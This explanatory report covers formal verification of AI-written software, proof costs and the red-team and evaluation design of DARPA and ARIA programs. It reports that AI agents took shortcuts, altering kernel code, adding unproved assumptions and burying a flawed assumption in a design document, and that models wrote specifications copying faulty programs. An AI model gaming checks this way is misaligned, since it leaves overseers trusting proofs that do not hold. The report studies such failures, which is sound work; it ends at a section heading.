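Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the translation of informal requests into checkable specifications "intent formalization". He considers it the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. His opening example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another may want [1, 3, 4], with the 2 removed entirely because it appeared twice. An AI system can write a specification for either result, but only the user knows which one is right.

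Developers can still catch many specification errors before anyone writes the program. Lahiri proposes two tests that need only examples of inputs and correct outputs. A good specification should accept the correct outputs and reject altered versions of them. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the faulty specification of the shared-elements function accepts the correct answer, [2, 3]. It also accepts [2] when the tester deletes the 3, so it is too weak. The altered outputs have to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems make, or the test will miss the errors that matter.

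Another approach is to ask the user about cases where the request is ambiguous. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and the programs were short, but the result shows that people can often recognize what they want in an example even if they couldn't have written the rule.

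AI systems have made the most progress at writing specifications where a standard already exists. Lahiri reports that the AI system 3DGen turned written descriptions of 20 network formats into formal specifications, from which a verified tool generated the code. The descriptions were long and informal, but engineers had already agreed on what they meant.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested how often AI-written specifications match what people asked for. Six AI models wrote specifications for 164 small programming tasks, each with a description and a correct program. A specification passed only if an AI system could prove that it accepted every correct output (about 756 per task) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 tasks (28%) and the worst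 on two.

These scores probably understate how good the specifications were, because a correct specification could fail if the AI did not find a proof. When Yang and colleagues tested their own hand-written specifications, the best AI prover could show for only 50 of the 164 that they accepted all the correct outputs. The best model's score of 46 is close to that limit.

Faulty programs make a harder test, because the AI may treat the program as a guide to what the user wanted. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,403 human-written programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three AI models each program and its written requirement, without mentioning that the program might be wrong. Verification of a faulty program should fail if the specification matches the requirement.

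Each of the three models wrote such a specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5 did best, with 235 of 903. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify another 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been right. The result is therefore a conservative estimate for that model and may be a poor guide to stronger ones.

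A rarer but more worrying error was writing a specification that faulty programs passed. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 of these and GPT-5.4-mini wrote 83. For every model, more than half of them described the faulty program's behavior instead of the required behavior. Anyone who relied on these specifications would have had a valid proof that a broken program was correct.

One contest problem, for example, asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by a ring at each step. A correct program calculates 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier proved at once that the program matched it. When it was also given the requirement, it described the diamond ring by ring, as the problem does, and the verifier could not complete the proof. The copied formula was easier to prove because it restated the program. If the program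 had wrongly ended in + 2, a copied specification would have passed just as quickly. Developers who reward an AI system for successful proofs may therefore teach it to write specifications that capture less of what the user wanted.

Anyone who uses AI to generate specifications also has to check that the model hasn't changed the code to fit the specification. According to *Spec-Harness* (2026), existing methods don't check for this. Telling a substantial specification from a trivial one has mostly required expert reviewers, and there are too few of them to check thousands of specifications.

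All these tests use small programs with answers that people can agree on. Sorting has a right answer, so a tester can alter that answer and check whether the specification rejects the altered version. To audit a specification of harmful advice in the same way, testers would first have to agree on which advice is harmful.

For AI agents, *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes specifications whose conditions can be written in natural language or combine a neural network with formal rules. For example, an agent might have to follow the rule "never send private information to a stranger". Software can formally check that every outgoing message goes through a filter, but identifying private information may still require a neural network.

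## What does proof cost, and what can a safety budget buy?

For decades, it took a few specialists years to write the proofs for every few thousand lines of code. AI agents can now write such proofs, and in 2026 two researchers used them to verify a small operating-system kernel in 102 days. But people still have to decide what to prove, model the machine that the software runs on, and check that the finished theorem means what they intended. Nobody has shown that AI makes this work much cheaper.

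### What the published figures count

Researchers usually report proof effort, the labor needed to verify a system, in person-years. Published totals for seL4 range from 11 to 27 because they count different things.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in 2009 that they spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the seL4 kernel and about 20 proving it correct. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, leaving about 11 for the proof of seL4 itself. The team later proved security properties and extended the proof to the compiled program. By 2018 all the proofs specific to seL4 had taken 18 person-years, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

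In ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals for verified security software, Ammann says seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, but she gives no breakdown. Her total matches the 18 person-years for the proof plus nine for tools, so it probably excludes the kernel's design. Her line count seems to include about 600 lines of assembly code, which the original proof did not cover.

Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, reported in 2009 that the verified compiler had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and took about three person-years. About 14% of those lines were the compiler and 76% were the proof. Ammann's figures of roughly 100,000 lines and six person-years presumably describe a later, larger version. A third project, IronFleet, came from Microsoft Research in 2015. Its team spent about 3.7 person-years developing a method for verifying software that runs across several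 machines and using it to build two programs.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | What the person-years cover | Person-years per 1,000 lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000, with libraries | 11 | Proof of the kernel only | 1.3 |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000, with libraries | 20 | Proof, tools and libraries | 2.3 |
| seL4 (ARIA's figure) | 9,300 | Not given | 27 | Probably the later proofs as well | 2.9 |
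| CompCert (2009) | About 5,900 | About 32,000 | 3 | Compiler and proof | 0.5 |
| IronFleet (2015) | About 5,100 | About 39,000 | 3.7 | Method, two programs and their proofs | 0.7 |

At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the lowest seL4 figure comes to about $250 per line of code and the highest to about $580.

Proof effort differs between projects partly because of their programming languages. Leroy's team wrote most of CompCert in Coq itself, whose programs are easy to reason about. seL4 is written in C, where a pointer may refer to almost any part of memory, so the team repeatedly had to prove that changing one piece of data left the others alone. The first proof of its kind also takes more work than the next. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues expected that verifying a similar kernel by the same method would take six person-years, compared with 11 for seL4.

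### The cost of changing verified code

A proof about one version of a program does not cover the next. The seL4 team gave two examples in 2009. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and the team repaired the proof in less than a week. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months of design and coding, then 1.5 to 2 person-years of re-proof. The proof relies on facts that must stay true throughout the kernel. A large new feature can affect many of them, so the team had to return to proofs about code it had not changed.

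HACMS avoided most of this cost by using the kernel unmodified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that Boeing's engineers, not verification researchers, did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter's software around seL4. As more vehicles use the same kernel, the original 20 or so person-years of work are spread across more of them. Klein and colleagues claim that teams can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. They built the kernel, so they have an interest in that conclusion, and they don't report what the helicopter work cost.

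DARPA's PROVERS program (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) aims to make verified software cheaper to maintain. Cofer (2024) explains in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* that the goal is for ordinary developers at defense companies to write verified software and maintain it in small steps. Cofer leads a team of companies and universities working on several parts of the problem.

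Proofcraft, a company that employs some of seL4's original verifiers, is splitting the kernel's proof into a general part and a part that depends on the processor. It wants to prove the general part once, for any hardware that meets a list of conditions. For each new platform, software would then extract the settings and check them against the list, so an expert would no longer have to revise the proof.

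The team also automatically reanalyzes a system's architecture whenever an engineer submits a change, and emails the engineer if a property no longer holds. HACMS engineers used the same analysis tool, AGREE, but the team now aims to fit it into developers' existing routine. The University of Kansas is working on machine learning that repairs broken proofs.

Collins Aerospace planned to test this by changing the requirements for a small army drone and seeing whether the tools could keep up with the changes. Cofer described these plans in October 2024, before there were savings to measure.

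### What a program's money buys

HACMS cost $80 million, of which $18 million went to the air team, or about $4 million a year for five organizations. That money did not pay for the original seL4 proof, which was completed three years before HACMS began. If HACMS is used to estimate a safety program's cost, the estimate should therefore also include any verified foundation the new program lacks.

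ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has £59 million, as Ammann states on its web page, including £20 million for the security software call. She plans to fund three to six building teams at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, plus one red team at £2 million to £3 million. A building team would typically have two to four people and work for up to 15 months, or 2.5 to 5 person-years if it runs the full term. Six teams would therefore supply 15 to 30 person-years, about as much labor as seL4 alone took.

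The teams are to work in eight-week sprints, with six weeks for building and proving before the red team attacks. In six weeks, two people supply

2 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.23 person-years,

and four people supply about 0.46. How much faster they would have to be than the seL4 team to finish a proof of that size in one sprint depends on which total one uses.

| Person-years for an seL4-sized proof | Speedup needed with four people | Speedup needed with two people |
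|---|---|---|
| 27 (ARIA's figure) | 59 times | 117 times |
| 11 (kernel proof only) | 24 times | 48 times |
| 6 (the team's estimate for a second kernel) | 13 times | 26 times |

The last row is the fairest comparison for a team that can use existing tools and methods, and the first row suits a team that has to invent them. Ammann wants a first target that is useful in itself, followed by harder ones that build on it, rather than something like seL4 in the first sprint. For SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely, a team might begin with the code that handles messages from users who have not yet logged in, and end with a complete server that could replace existing ones.

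### How AI has changed the price

In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each, a task they call vericoding. The success rates quoted in Ammann's call are 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust), and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. The sets of tasks also differed, so the rates are a poor way to rank the three. They now mainly show what AI could do before agents began to work on large proofs for days at a time.

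Earlier AI systems for proof predicted one step at a time and searched among the possibilities. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving an ordinary coding agent an entire lemma, an intermediate theorem in a larger proof, without prescribing how to prove it.

Early in 2026 the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, in Lean. Ammann reports in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

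decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*.

This property is valuable because a compression library that corrupts files is worse than useless. But a pair of functions that returned every file unchanged, without compressing anything, would satisfy it too. The proof also covers only the new Lean version, not the C library that computers already run, so people benefit only if they switch.

Two projects have published what they spent on AI models. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports spending $139, or about seven cents a line, to turn a written mathematical proof into 1,938 lines that the proof assistant Isabelle could check. *EconCSLib* (2026), a large library of economics and computer science results in Lean, cost about $16,400. Both projects translated results people had already proved on paper, which is easier than finding a proof about a program for the first time.

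The strongest evidence about software comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, not far from the size of seL4. In some ways xv6 is harder to verify than seL4, because several processors run it at once, interrupts can arrive while it is working, and its file system has to survive a power failure.

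The proof covers the compiled program, byte by byte, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. Under one of the theorems, a user who types a command to print "hello world" can see only those words or one of a list of errors. During the work, the researchers found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it.

The two of them finished in 102 days, which is at most 0.56 person-years. Per line of code, that is about one-fifteenth of the seL4 team's 11 person-years and about one thirty-fifth of ARIA's 27. The project took about two and a half times as long as one of ARIA's six-week building periods, so this pair could not have finished an seL4-sized proof in one period, though they did not miss by a wide margin.

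The comparison makes AI look better than it should in some respects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had been verifying file systems for more than a decade, and xv6 comes from Kaashoek's teaching. Unlike the seL4 team, they didn't prove that one process can't learn another's data. They also didn't prove that the system will ever respond, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy their theorem, although anyone can run xv6 and see that it prints. In another respect, the comparison understates AI's advantage, because the 102 days include building the proof framework from scratch and the 11 person-years for seL4 don't include that work.

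Proof length is no longer a useful measure of cost. AI agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof for xv6, or about 190 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. Some of those lines cover the user programs, but much of the proof is detail that no person would want to write. The agents replaced general proof commands, which save human effort but run slowly, with long, specialized arguments that the computer can check faster.

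The proofs also became quick to maintain. Any change to the source code can move addresses in the compiled kernel and break proofs that mention them. The researchers moved to a new version of xv6 26 times, and the median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new code performed an extra check and the specification had to change to match. Together, the updates used only 1.8% of the project's agent time. This supports the PROVERS premise that software could repair proofs, but most of the changes were small, and the agents were repairing proofs that agents had written.

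Proofs still take extra compute in everyday programming. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on real software problems, some with a verifier for Python. Ordinary attempts at a fix used about 200,000 input tokens on average, while attempts that had to end in a verified fix used about 438,000. This roughly twofold increase is small beside the roughly ninefold difference between proving seL4 and writing it, but the agents were making single fixes, not building whole systems.

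### What £200,000 of computing could supply

Ammann expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, on average. Over seven sprints that would be up to £1.4 million, about half of a typical award.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid under $3,000 for subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's AI system, plus the rent of some cloud computers. Subscriptions have a flat price, however, and a funder cannot assume that heavy users will always get such a bargain. Their records show about 171.8 billion tokens of input that the system had stored from earlier requests, 2.5 billion of new input and 235 million of output. *EconCSLib* gives the rates for a comparable model, GPT-5.5, as of June 2026. They work out at $0.50, $5 and $30 per million tokens respectively. At those rates the xv6 proof would have cost

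$85,900 + $12,500 + $7,100 ≈ $105,000.

The true figure would be somewhat higher because the records are missing about 9% of the project's sessions. Even at one dollar to the pound, the allowance for a single sprint would pay for nearly two such proofs.

Computing is therefore unlikely to be what holds these teams back. Some of the time they spend waiting is for proof checkers rather than AI models. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a single step in one part of the seL4 proof takes over a minute to process, and that rebuilding the whole xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. A team can buy more processors, but agents working on the same proof file still have to wait for its slowest steps.

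Money cannot easily replace the two to four people who direct the agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words. Most were brief orders to finish a particular proof, but in the long ones they chose which abstractions to use or rejected an agent's design.

### Costs that AI has not been shown to cut

Kaashoek and Zeldovich several times gave an agent a goal they did not fully understand. The agent kept adding lemmas and special cases for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of the hardest problems took three attempts each. Failed attempts were still useful, because a quick proof that breaks down at one difficult case shows where the specification is wrong. But strengthening a specification remained the slowest part of the project, since each change affected many files.

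Agents also took shortcuts. Asked to prove a function that contained a bug, one agent missed the bug, altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around the problem. In another case, the theorem that files survive a crash was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption among many other details in a design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked whether the work was finished. The proof checker could not have detected the flaw, because the proof was valid.

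People therefore still have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on. For the theorem about what a user sees, those definitions take up 4,627 lines, about 70% of the length of the kernel, plus roughly 21,000 lines that describe the processor. A longer proof doesn't add to this reading, but a more ambitious guarantee usually does.

Smaller projects face the same cost. Reviewers of *Just Type It in Isabelle!* spent their time comparing its theorems and definitions with the original paper, since Isabelle had already checked the reasoning. *EconCSLib* reports using its system only sparsely for human checks, which it calls the "expensive" part of the process. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is enthusiastic about the economics of verification by AI, and describes how one person directed a fleet of agents to design a chip in evenings and weekends. But it too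 concludes that while AI has cut the cost of producing proofs, it has not by itself cut the cost of trusting them.

The model of the machine needs checking as well. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took their processor model from the organization that maintains the RISC-V standard and wrote their own models of memory and devices. They then ran 77 tests comparing the combined model with a simulator and two other RISC-V processor designs, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, the disk in their model carried out requests in the order it received them, but the simulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and had to revise the proof of the disk software.

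Each of these devices has a manual or a working example to test against. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, the model of these devices was a world model that covered a very small and well-documented part of the world. A model of how a medical treatment affects patients, or of how people respond to an AI's advice, would need far more checking, and each test would be slower and more expensive.

Existing kernels also remain hard for AI to verify. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026) described the proof work on seL4 as still largely human-driven. Its research team was training a model to prove individual theorems, a much smaller task than running a whole project.

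### Why lines of code are a poor measure for learned behavior

Person-years per line is a reasonable, if rough, measure of proof effort for software that people or AI agents write, because the code determines what the software does. But a neural network's behavior depends mostly on its parameters, and the program that runs a trained network can be a few hundred lines long. At 2.9 person-years per 1,000 lines, verifying a 500-line program would take about 1.5 person-years, but the proof would show only that the computer multiplies and adds the numbers as designed.

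Parameter count doesn't reliably predict the cost of verifying a neural network either, as the 2026 competition for network verifiers showed. The cost depends on the network's design, the property being proved and the size of the input region, and nobody can reliably predict it from one number.

A budget for learned behavior has to separate the labor of writing properties and models from the cost of checking them:

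total cost = labor for properties and models + (properties × retrained versions × computing per check).

The second part can be small. The competition's aircraft-taxiing benchmark has 60 questions with an average time limit of 15 minutes. If an engineer retrained the network every week, repeating all the checks would take at most 780 machine-hours a year. The engineer would not need to repeat the proof of a monitor or a kernel.

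A verifier checking a neural network may also use up any budget without reaching an answer, whereas a team proving conventional code can usually finish by spending more if it has the right program and specification. But the larger uncertainty is the labor in the first part of the formula, because nobody has a specification to price for tasks such as recognizing pedestrians.

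## What do independent evaluators and go/no-go decisions add?

The xv6 researchers nearly failed to notice that a theorem was worthless, because its proof was valid. An agency that pays several teams to write proofs cannot rely on each team to catch such errors in its own work, so DARPA and ARIA hire outsiders to attack what the teams build. DARPA also pays separate organizations to measure progress. At both agencies, the program's own managers decide whether a project continues.

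### What is left to attack after a proof

In her 2026 call for verified security software, Ammann gives three reasons for hiring a red team. The specification may be incomplete, the threat model may leave out attacks that happen in practice, and something in the trusted computing base may fail once people use the software.

One of her sample projects shows how this could happen. WireGuard is a widely used system for encrypted private networks. A team would build the control software that decides which devices may join a WireGuard network, and would prove that each device can reach only what the access policy permits. If the specification required the software to cut off a stolen laptop eventually but set no deadline, the thief could keep using the network during the delay and the proof would still hold. The project also relies on a separate system to issue identities. An attacker who talks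 a help desk into issuing one gets a valid device, and the verified software correctly lets it in.

Ammann's claim that proof can favor defenders explicitly excludes the help-desk trick. It covers only attacks on the behavior of code, which she estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from deceived people, compromised suppliers and similar weaknesses that a proof about code does not address.

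### Who attacks, who measures and who decides

Attackers look for ways to make a system fail and report what they find. Evaluators try to compare projects, ideally by giving them all the same task. The two jobs can conflict, because an attacker finds the most by concentrating on the weakest system, while a fair comparison needs equal effort on each. The funder's staff use both kinds of evidence to decide whether to continue, redirect or stop the work.

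HACMS relied mainly on attackers for independent evaluation. Avionics Magazine (2016) identifies the air team's opponents as Draper, a research company, and AIS, a firm that tests computer security.

The Assured Autonomy program had four kinds of contractor, none of them a red team. Neema gave the testing to the teams that supplied the vehicles, which were to set the challenge problems and check the results by experiment. DARPA would not choose the same company to supply vehicles and build tools, but the separation was looser in practice. According to ExecutiveBiz, Boeing worked with the University of California at Berkeley and others to create a toolkit called VerifAI, which they tried on Boeing's simulator and test aircraft. Neema wanted the teams to work closely together, and the tool builders could hardly have understood the aircraft otherwise, but Boeing was not an independent evaluator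 of a toolkit it had helped create.

DARPA separated the jobs more strictly in PROVERS, its program to make verified software cheaper to maintain. DARPA (2023) announced a red team and a separate government-funded research center to evaluate the results. The center is Sandia National Laboratories, which may do no other work in the program, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

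A third program, ANSR, combines neural networks with explicit rules and logical reasoning. Its planned demonstration is a drone that surveys a crowded city without a human pilot. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) requires one team to attack the technology and measure how well it performs.

| Program | Phases | Attackers | Who measures results |
|---|---|---|---|
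| Assured Autonomy | 18, 15 and 15 months | None planned | The teams that supply the vehicles |
| ANSR | 18, 15 and 15 months | One red team | The same red team |
| PROVERS | 12, 18 and 12 months | One red team | Sandia |
| ARIA's 2026 security call | Eight-week sprints | One red team | ARIA's program team, partly from the red team's reports |

None of these programs gives every project the same test. PROVERS teams choose their own systems and propose the properties they will prove, so Sandia cannot simply rank them. The organizers of VNN-COMP can rank network verifiers because they test every tool on the same problems.

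### Measured targets

DARPA sets targets for the end of each phase. Neema offered bidders these for Assured Autonomy as an illustration.

| Measure | Before the program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying quantities a tool can handle | 10 or more, with no learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Share of computing resources that monitoring uses | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
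| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 100–1,000 | 10–100 |

The last row shows how much a target can change the kind of evidence a program produces. If a vehicle completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3%, and after 10 it is 26%. A team that met the final target would have to get almost all its remaining confidence from models and proofs, which most need outside scrutiny.

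A team can also meet a numerical target by choosing an easy problem. A building with 100 rooms, each with its own thermostat, has 100 varying temperatures, but if the rooms don't affect one another, a tool can verify them one at a time. Neema partly guarded against this by having the vehicle teams set the problems and by requiring more complex learned components in each phase.

PROVERS has a similar difficulty. One of its measures is the percentage of proof lines that people must change by hand after an update. A bidder asked how this could be meaningful, since it would vary hugely with the update and the proof system. DARPA replied that the measure reflects how far automation reduces the need for scarce experts. Reducing that need is a sensible aim, but the percentage also depends on the length of the proof. If an update forces someone to rewrite 50 lines, the figure is 5% for a proof of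 1,000 lines and 0.5% for one of 10,000. AI agents write very long proofs, so they could improve this score without saving anyone any work.

The result also depends on which updates are tested. DARPA's example of success was Amazon, whose software automatically repaired the proofs for a security library after 953 of 956 code changes in a year. A different mix of changes might have given a much lower figure. In PROVERS, the teams that supply the systems also propose the changes, and DARPA said the changes were not meant to be surprises. According to Cofer's slides, Collins Aerospace both helps build the tools and supplies the changes that will test them. His team may well choose hard changes, but it has no incentive to look for one that would defeat its own tools.

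HigherGov's *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)* lists another measure, the percentage of the red team's serious findings that remain after evaluation. This encourages builders to fix what the attackers find, but weaker attackers can produce a better score. If the attackers find ten serious flaws and the builders fix nine, the score is 10%. If weaker attackers find two and the builders fix both, the score is a perfect 0%.

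The program's most convincing test is harder to manipulate. In phase 1, experts in formal methods may use the tools without limit. By phase 3, developers without that training have to carry out the demonstration. The program aims to make the tools usable by these developers, so the test measures its goal directly.

### Has DARPA dropped a team?

Scheduled reviews matter only if a project can fail them. DARPA told ANSR bidders that its metrics "may serve as the basis" for deciding whether progress justified more funding. That wording lets the agency continue work that misses a target or stop work that meets one.

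DARPA does stop projects, such as a satellite launch vehicle in 2015, but documented cases of verification teams losing funding at the end of a phase are harder to find. Solicitations and briefings can't include such cases because DARPA writes them before the work starts, and agencies seldom announce which contractors they dropped.

DARPA extended one Assured Autonomy contract's possible end date from May 2022 to September 2024 and raised its potential value by 27%, from about $10.0 million to $12.6 million, according to HigherGov. The contractor is in Malibu, California, and is probably HRL Laboratories, which is based there. The extension may have been a reward for good work, but a single contract cannot show how often DARPA made a no-go decision. Without a count of the teams that failed a review, it is impossible to tell how much these reviews improved the research.

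### ARIA's eight-week cycle

Ammann replaced long phases with sprints. In the first six weeks of each sprint, every building team writes and verifies a component against a declared specification and threat model. The red team can view this work throughout. It attacks in the seventh week and reports what it tried, what happened and how to reproduce any successful break. In the eighth week, the builders study the report and agree on their next target with ARIA's program team.

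One red team covers three to five building teams at once. An organization may apply for both roles, but Ammann will not appoint it to both. The builders receive research funding, while the red team has a service contract worth £2 million to £3 million, with payments tied to the sprints. Over seven sprints, that is £57,000 to £143,000 for each attack on one team's work, including the weeks of preparation.

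She does not want an ordinary penetration-testing firm, which would mostly look for the coding errors that a proof is supposed to rule out. Applicants had to explain how they would find gaps in specifications, false assumptions about trusted components, and failures in how people install and connect the software. They also had to use AI to find vulnerabilities.

Short cycles expose mistaken assumptions sooner. A HACMS team could work on a mistaken assumption for up to 18 months before the attackers tested it, while an ARIA team should hear about it within eight weeks. The first ARIA sprint was due to start on 1 September 2026, with the first attack in mid-October, so it is too early to say how well the arrangement works.

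In this call, ARIA approves each new target and schedules a larger review after the first three sprints, rather than setting a single go/no-go date. The program that Ammann now directs used a more traditional decision point in its February 2025 call, which offered £14.2 million to three to six teams for tools to support the original gatekeeper plan. Some teams would have 27 months to build the software that stores and checks mathematical models and proofs, and others would have 30 months to design interfaces for the people using it. After 12 months, ARIA would review each project and continue it, change its direction, or close it if ARIA saw no viable way forward.

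The criteria for that first year were modest. Teams building the checking software had to show that they could define its requirements. Interface designers had to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. These are reasonable early goals for a software project, but a team could meet them without producing any evidence that a safety guarantee would hold. Over the whole project, the interfaces' success depended on reviews from other teams in the program. As the intended users, those teams could judge whether an interface was convenient, but they also had a stake in the program's ideas.

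### How much a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a system has a flaw, but a failed one is only evidence that it has none. The strength of that evidence depends on the attackers' skill, time and access.

Suppose there is an even chance that a system contains one serious flaw, and that a particular red team would need six weeks on average to find it. If the team is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the probability that it misses the flaw in *t* weeks is *e*^(−*t*/6). After *t* weeks without a break, the probability that the flaw exists is

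*e*^(−*t*/6) ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*t*/6)).

If attackers find no flaw in a week, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to 46%. DARPA expected PROVERS attackers to have two to four weeks for each assessment, and four weeks without a finding would lower the probability to 34%. Six such weeks, the time HACMS allowed, would lower it to 27%.

The real week in ARIA's cycle provides more evidence than this suggests because the attackers have already watched the builders for six weeks, although they have to divide their attention among several teams. Later sprints can also add evidence. If a team keeps extending the same software, seven clean weeks would bring the probability down to 24%, but if it moves to a new target, the attackers start again.

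A red team with current AI tools can also learn more in a week than HACMS's attackers could. Ammann cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD flaw also shows that a clean record can quickly lose its value, since software that resisted every attacker one year may fall to AI systems the next.

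Narrow testing also weakens the evidence. In his PROVERS slides, Cofer quotes the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It found that military testers routinely took control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools, and that the Defense Department probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities because its testing was limited. He also quotes the department's own testing office, which warned that exercises seldom let red teams cause realistic damage, for fear of disrupting other training, and that this gives commanders a "false sense of confidence".

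PROVERS may have a gap of this kind. When a bidder asked whether the red team would look only for security vulnerabilities or also examine the requirements that the other teams were verifying, DARPA answered that it would focus on the security of the system. Attackers may still expose a bad requirement by exploiting it, but some errors in requirements give an attacker no opening, such as the mistaken conversion from feet to meters that would send a drone to the wrong height. Ammann's red team has a broader job, which is to test the full assurance case.

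ARIA's red team is less independent. ARIA chooses the team, pays it and takes its advice on how to design evaluations. The selection criteria include a genuine motivation to make AI-enabled formal methods work. People with that motivation will understand the proofs better than a skeptical outsider and may work harder, but they may also share the builders' view of which attacks matter. The call ties payment to the sprints and lists no reward for breaking in.

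Ammann does take precautions. She rejects applicants who see the role mainly as advising the builders, and she asks for honesty about what an evaluation can establish. The builders must publish their specifications and proofs, so critics not paid by ARIA can examine them. She wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record, but the call does not require anyone to publish them.

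### Attacking a claim about learned behavior

When a red team tests a guarantee about learned behavior, the most promising targets lie outside the proof. For example, the proofs about the taxiing network cover only images that a second network can generate. A red team would photograph the taxiway in rain, at dusk or with a truck parked beside it, and look for scenes that the generator cannot reproduce. If the aircraft left the taxiway in one of those scenes, the red team would have shown that the world model was incomplete.

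Evaluators could attack the specification by finding harm that it permits. For example, a rule that only requires the aircraft to stay within a certain distance of the center line would allow it to hit a person standing on that line. To test whether the model matches the real aircraft, they might load it unevenly or let a tire lose pressure, then measure whether it still turns as the equations predict. Little of this resembles hacking, so the best attackers would include pilots, mechanics and airport staff. ARIA's plan to consult people who operate critical systems about specifications would suit this work well.

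A runtime monitor gives attackers another target. Assured Autonomy's test aircraft stopped when it could not see, so an attacker could repeatedly obscure its camera until the aircraft was useless or had stopped somewhere dangerous. In the ANSR solicitation, DARPA made the related complaint that frequent use of the backup "compromises the ability to accomplish the mission".

Testers routinely attack chatbots, but they look for bad answers because developers don't offer proofs about a chatbot's behavior for them to try to refute. ANSR tries to test assurance claims about learned components more directly. One group of teams has to identify an "assured region", the conditions in which a system provably meets its specification, and estimate the risk outside it. The red team then has to challenge those claims, for example by changing the kinds of people and vehicles in a scene and how they move.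 DARPA's target is for performance to fall by less than 5%. The solicitation describes plans, so it isn't evidence that the attacks succeeded or even took place.

The 5% target also doesn't measure whether a guarantee is true. Suppose a team claims that its drone will never fly within two meters of a person in the assured region. Over 1,000 altered scenes in that region, the drone's map of the city might be only 2% less accurate than before, which meets the target. But if the drone came too close to someone in just one of those scenes, the claim would be false. A large drop in performance outside the assured region would not disprove the claim. DARPA acknowledged that trustworthiness is hard to quantify and made measuring it a research task for the red team.

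ARIA's 2026 call mostly avoids the problem by funding proofs about conventional software. One sample project comes close to addressing learned behavior. A team would verify that everything an AI system produces, including its commands to other programs, passes through a fixed series of checks before it can have any effect. The threat model treats the AI system itself as a possible attacker. The proof would not cover how well the checks work, and some of them may be neural networks. If the red team tricked the AI system into giving dangerous instructions that every check accepted, the theorem would still be true. The builders could fairly reply that they had made no claim about the quality of the checks. ARIA would then have to decide whether the red team had found a flaw in the project or only a reason to fund a different one.

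## What do the Cyber Grand Challenge and AIxCC show about prize competitions?

DARPA could rank the entrants in two prize competitions for software that finds and fixes security flaws on its own, whereas it cannot simply rank the teams in PROVERS. In each competition, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ended in 2025, all the finalists worked on the same programs, and computers scored their answers. The organizers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew what the entrants ought to find.

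### Seven machines in Las Vegas

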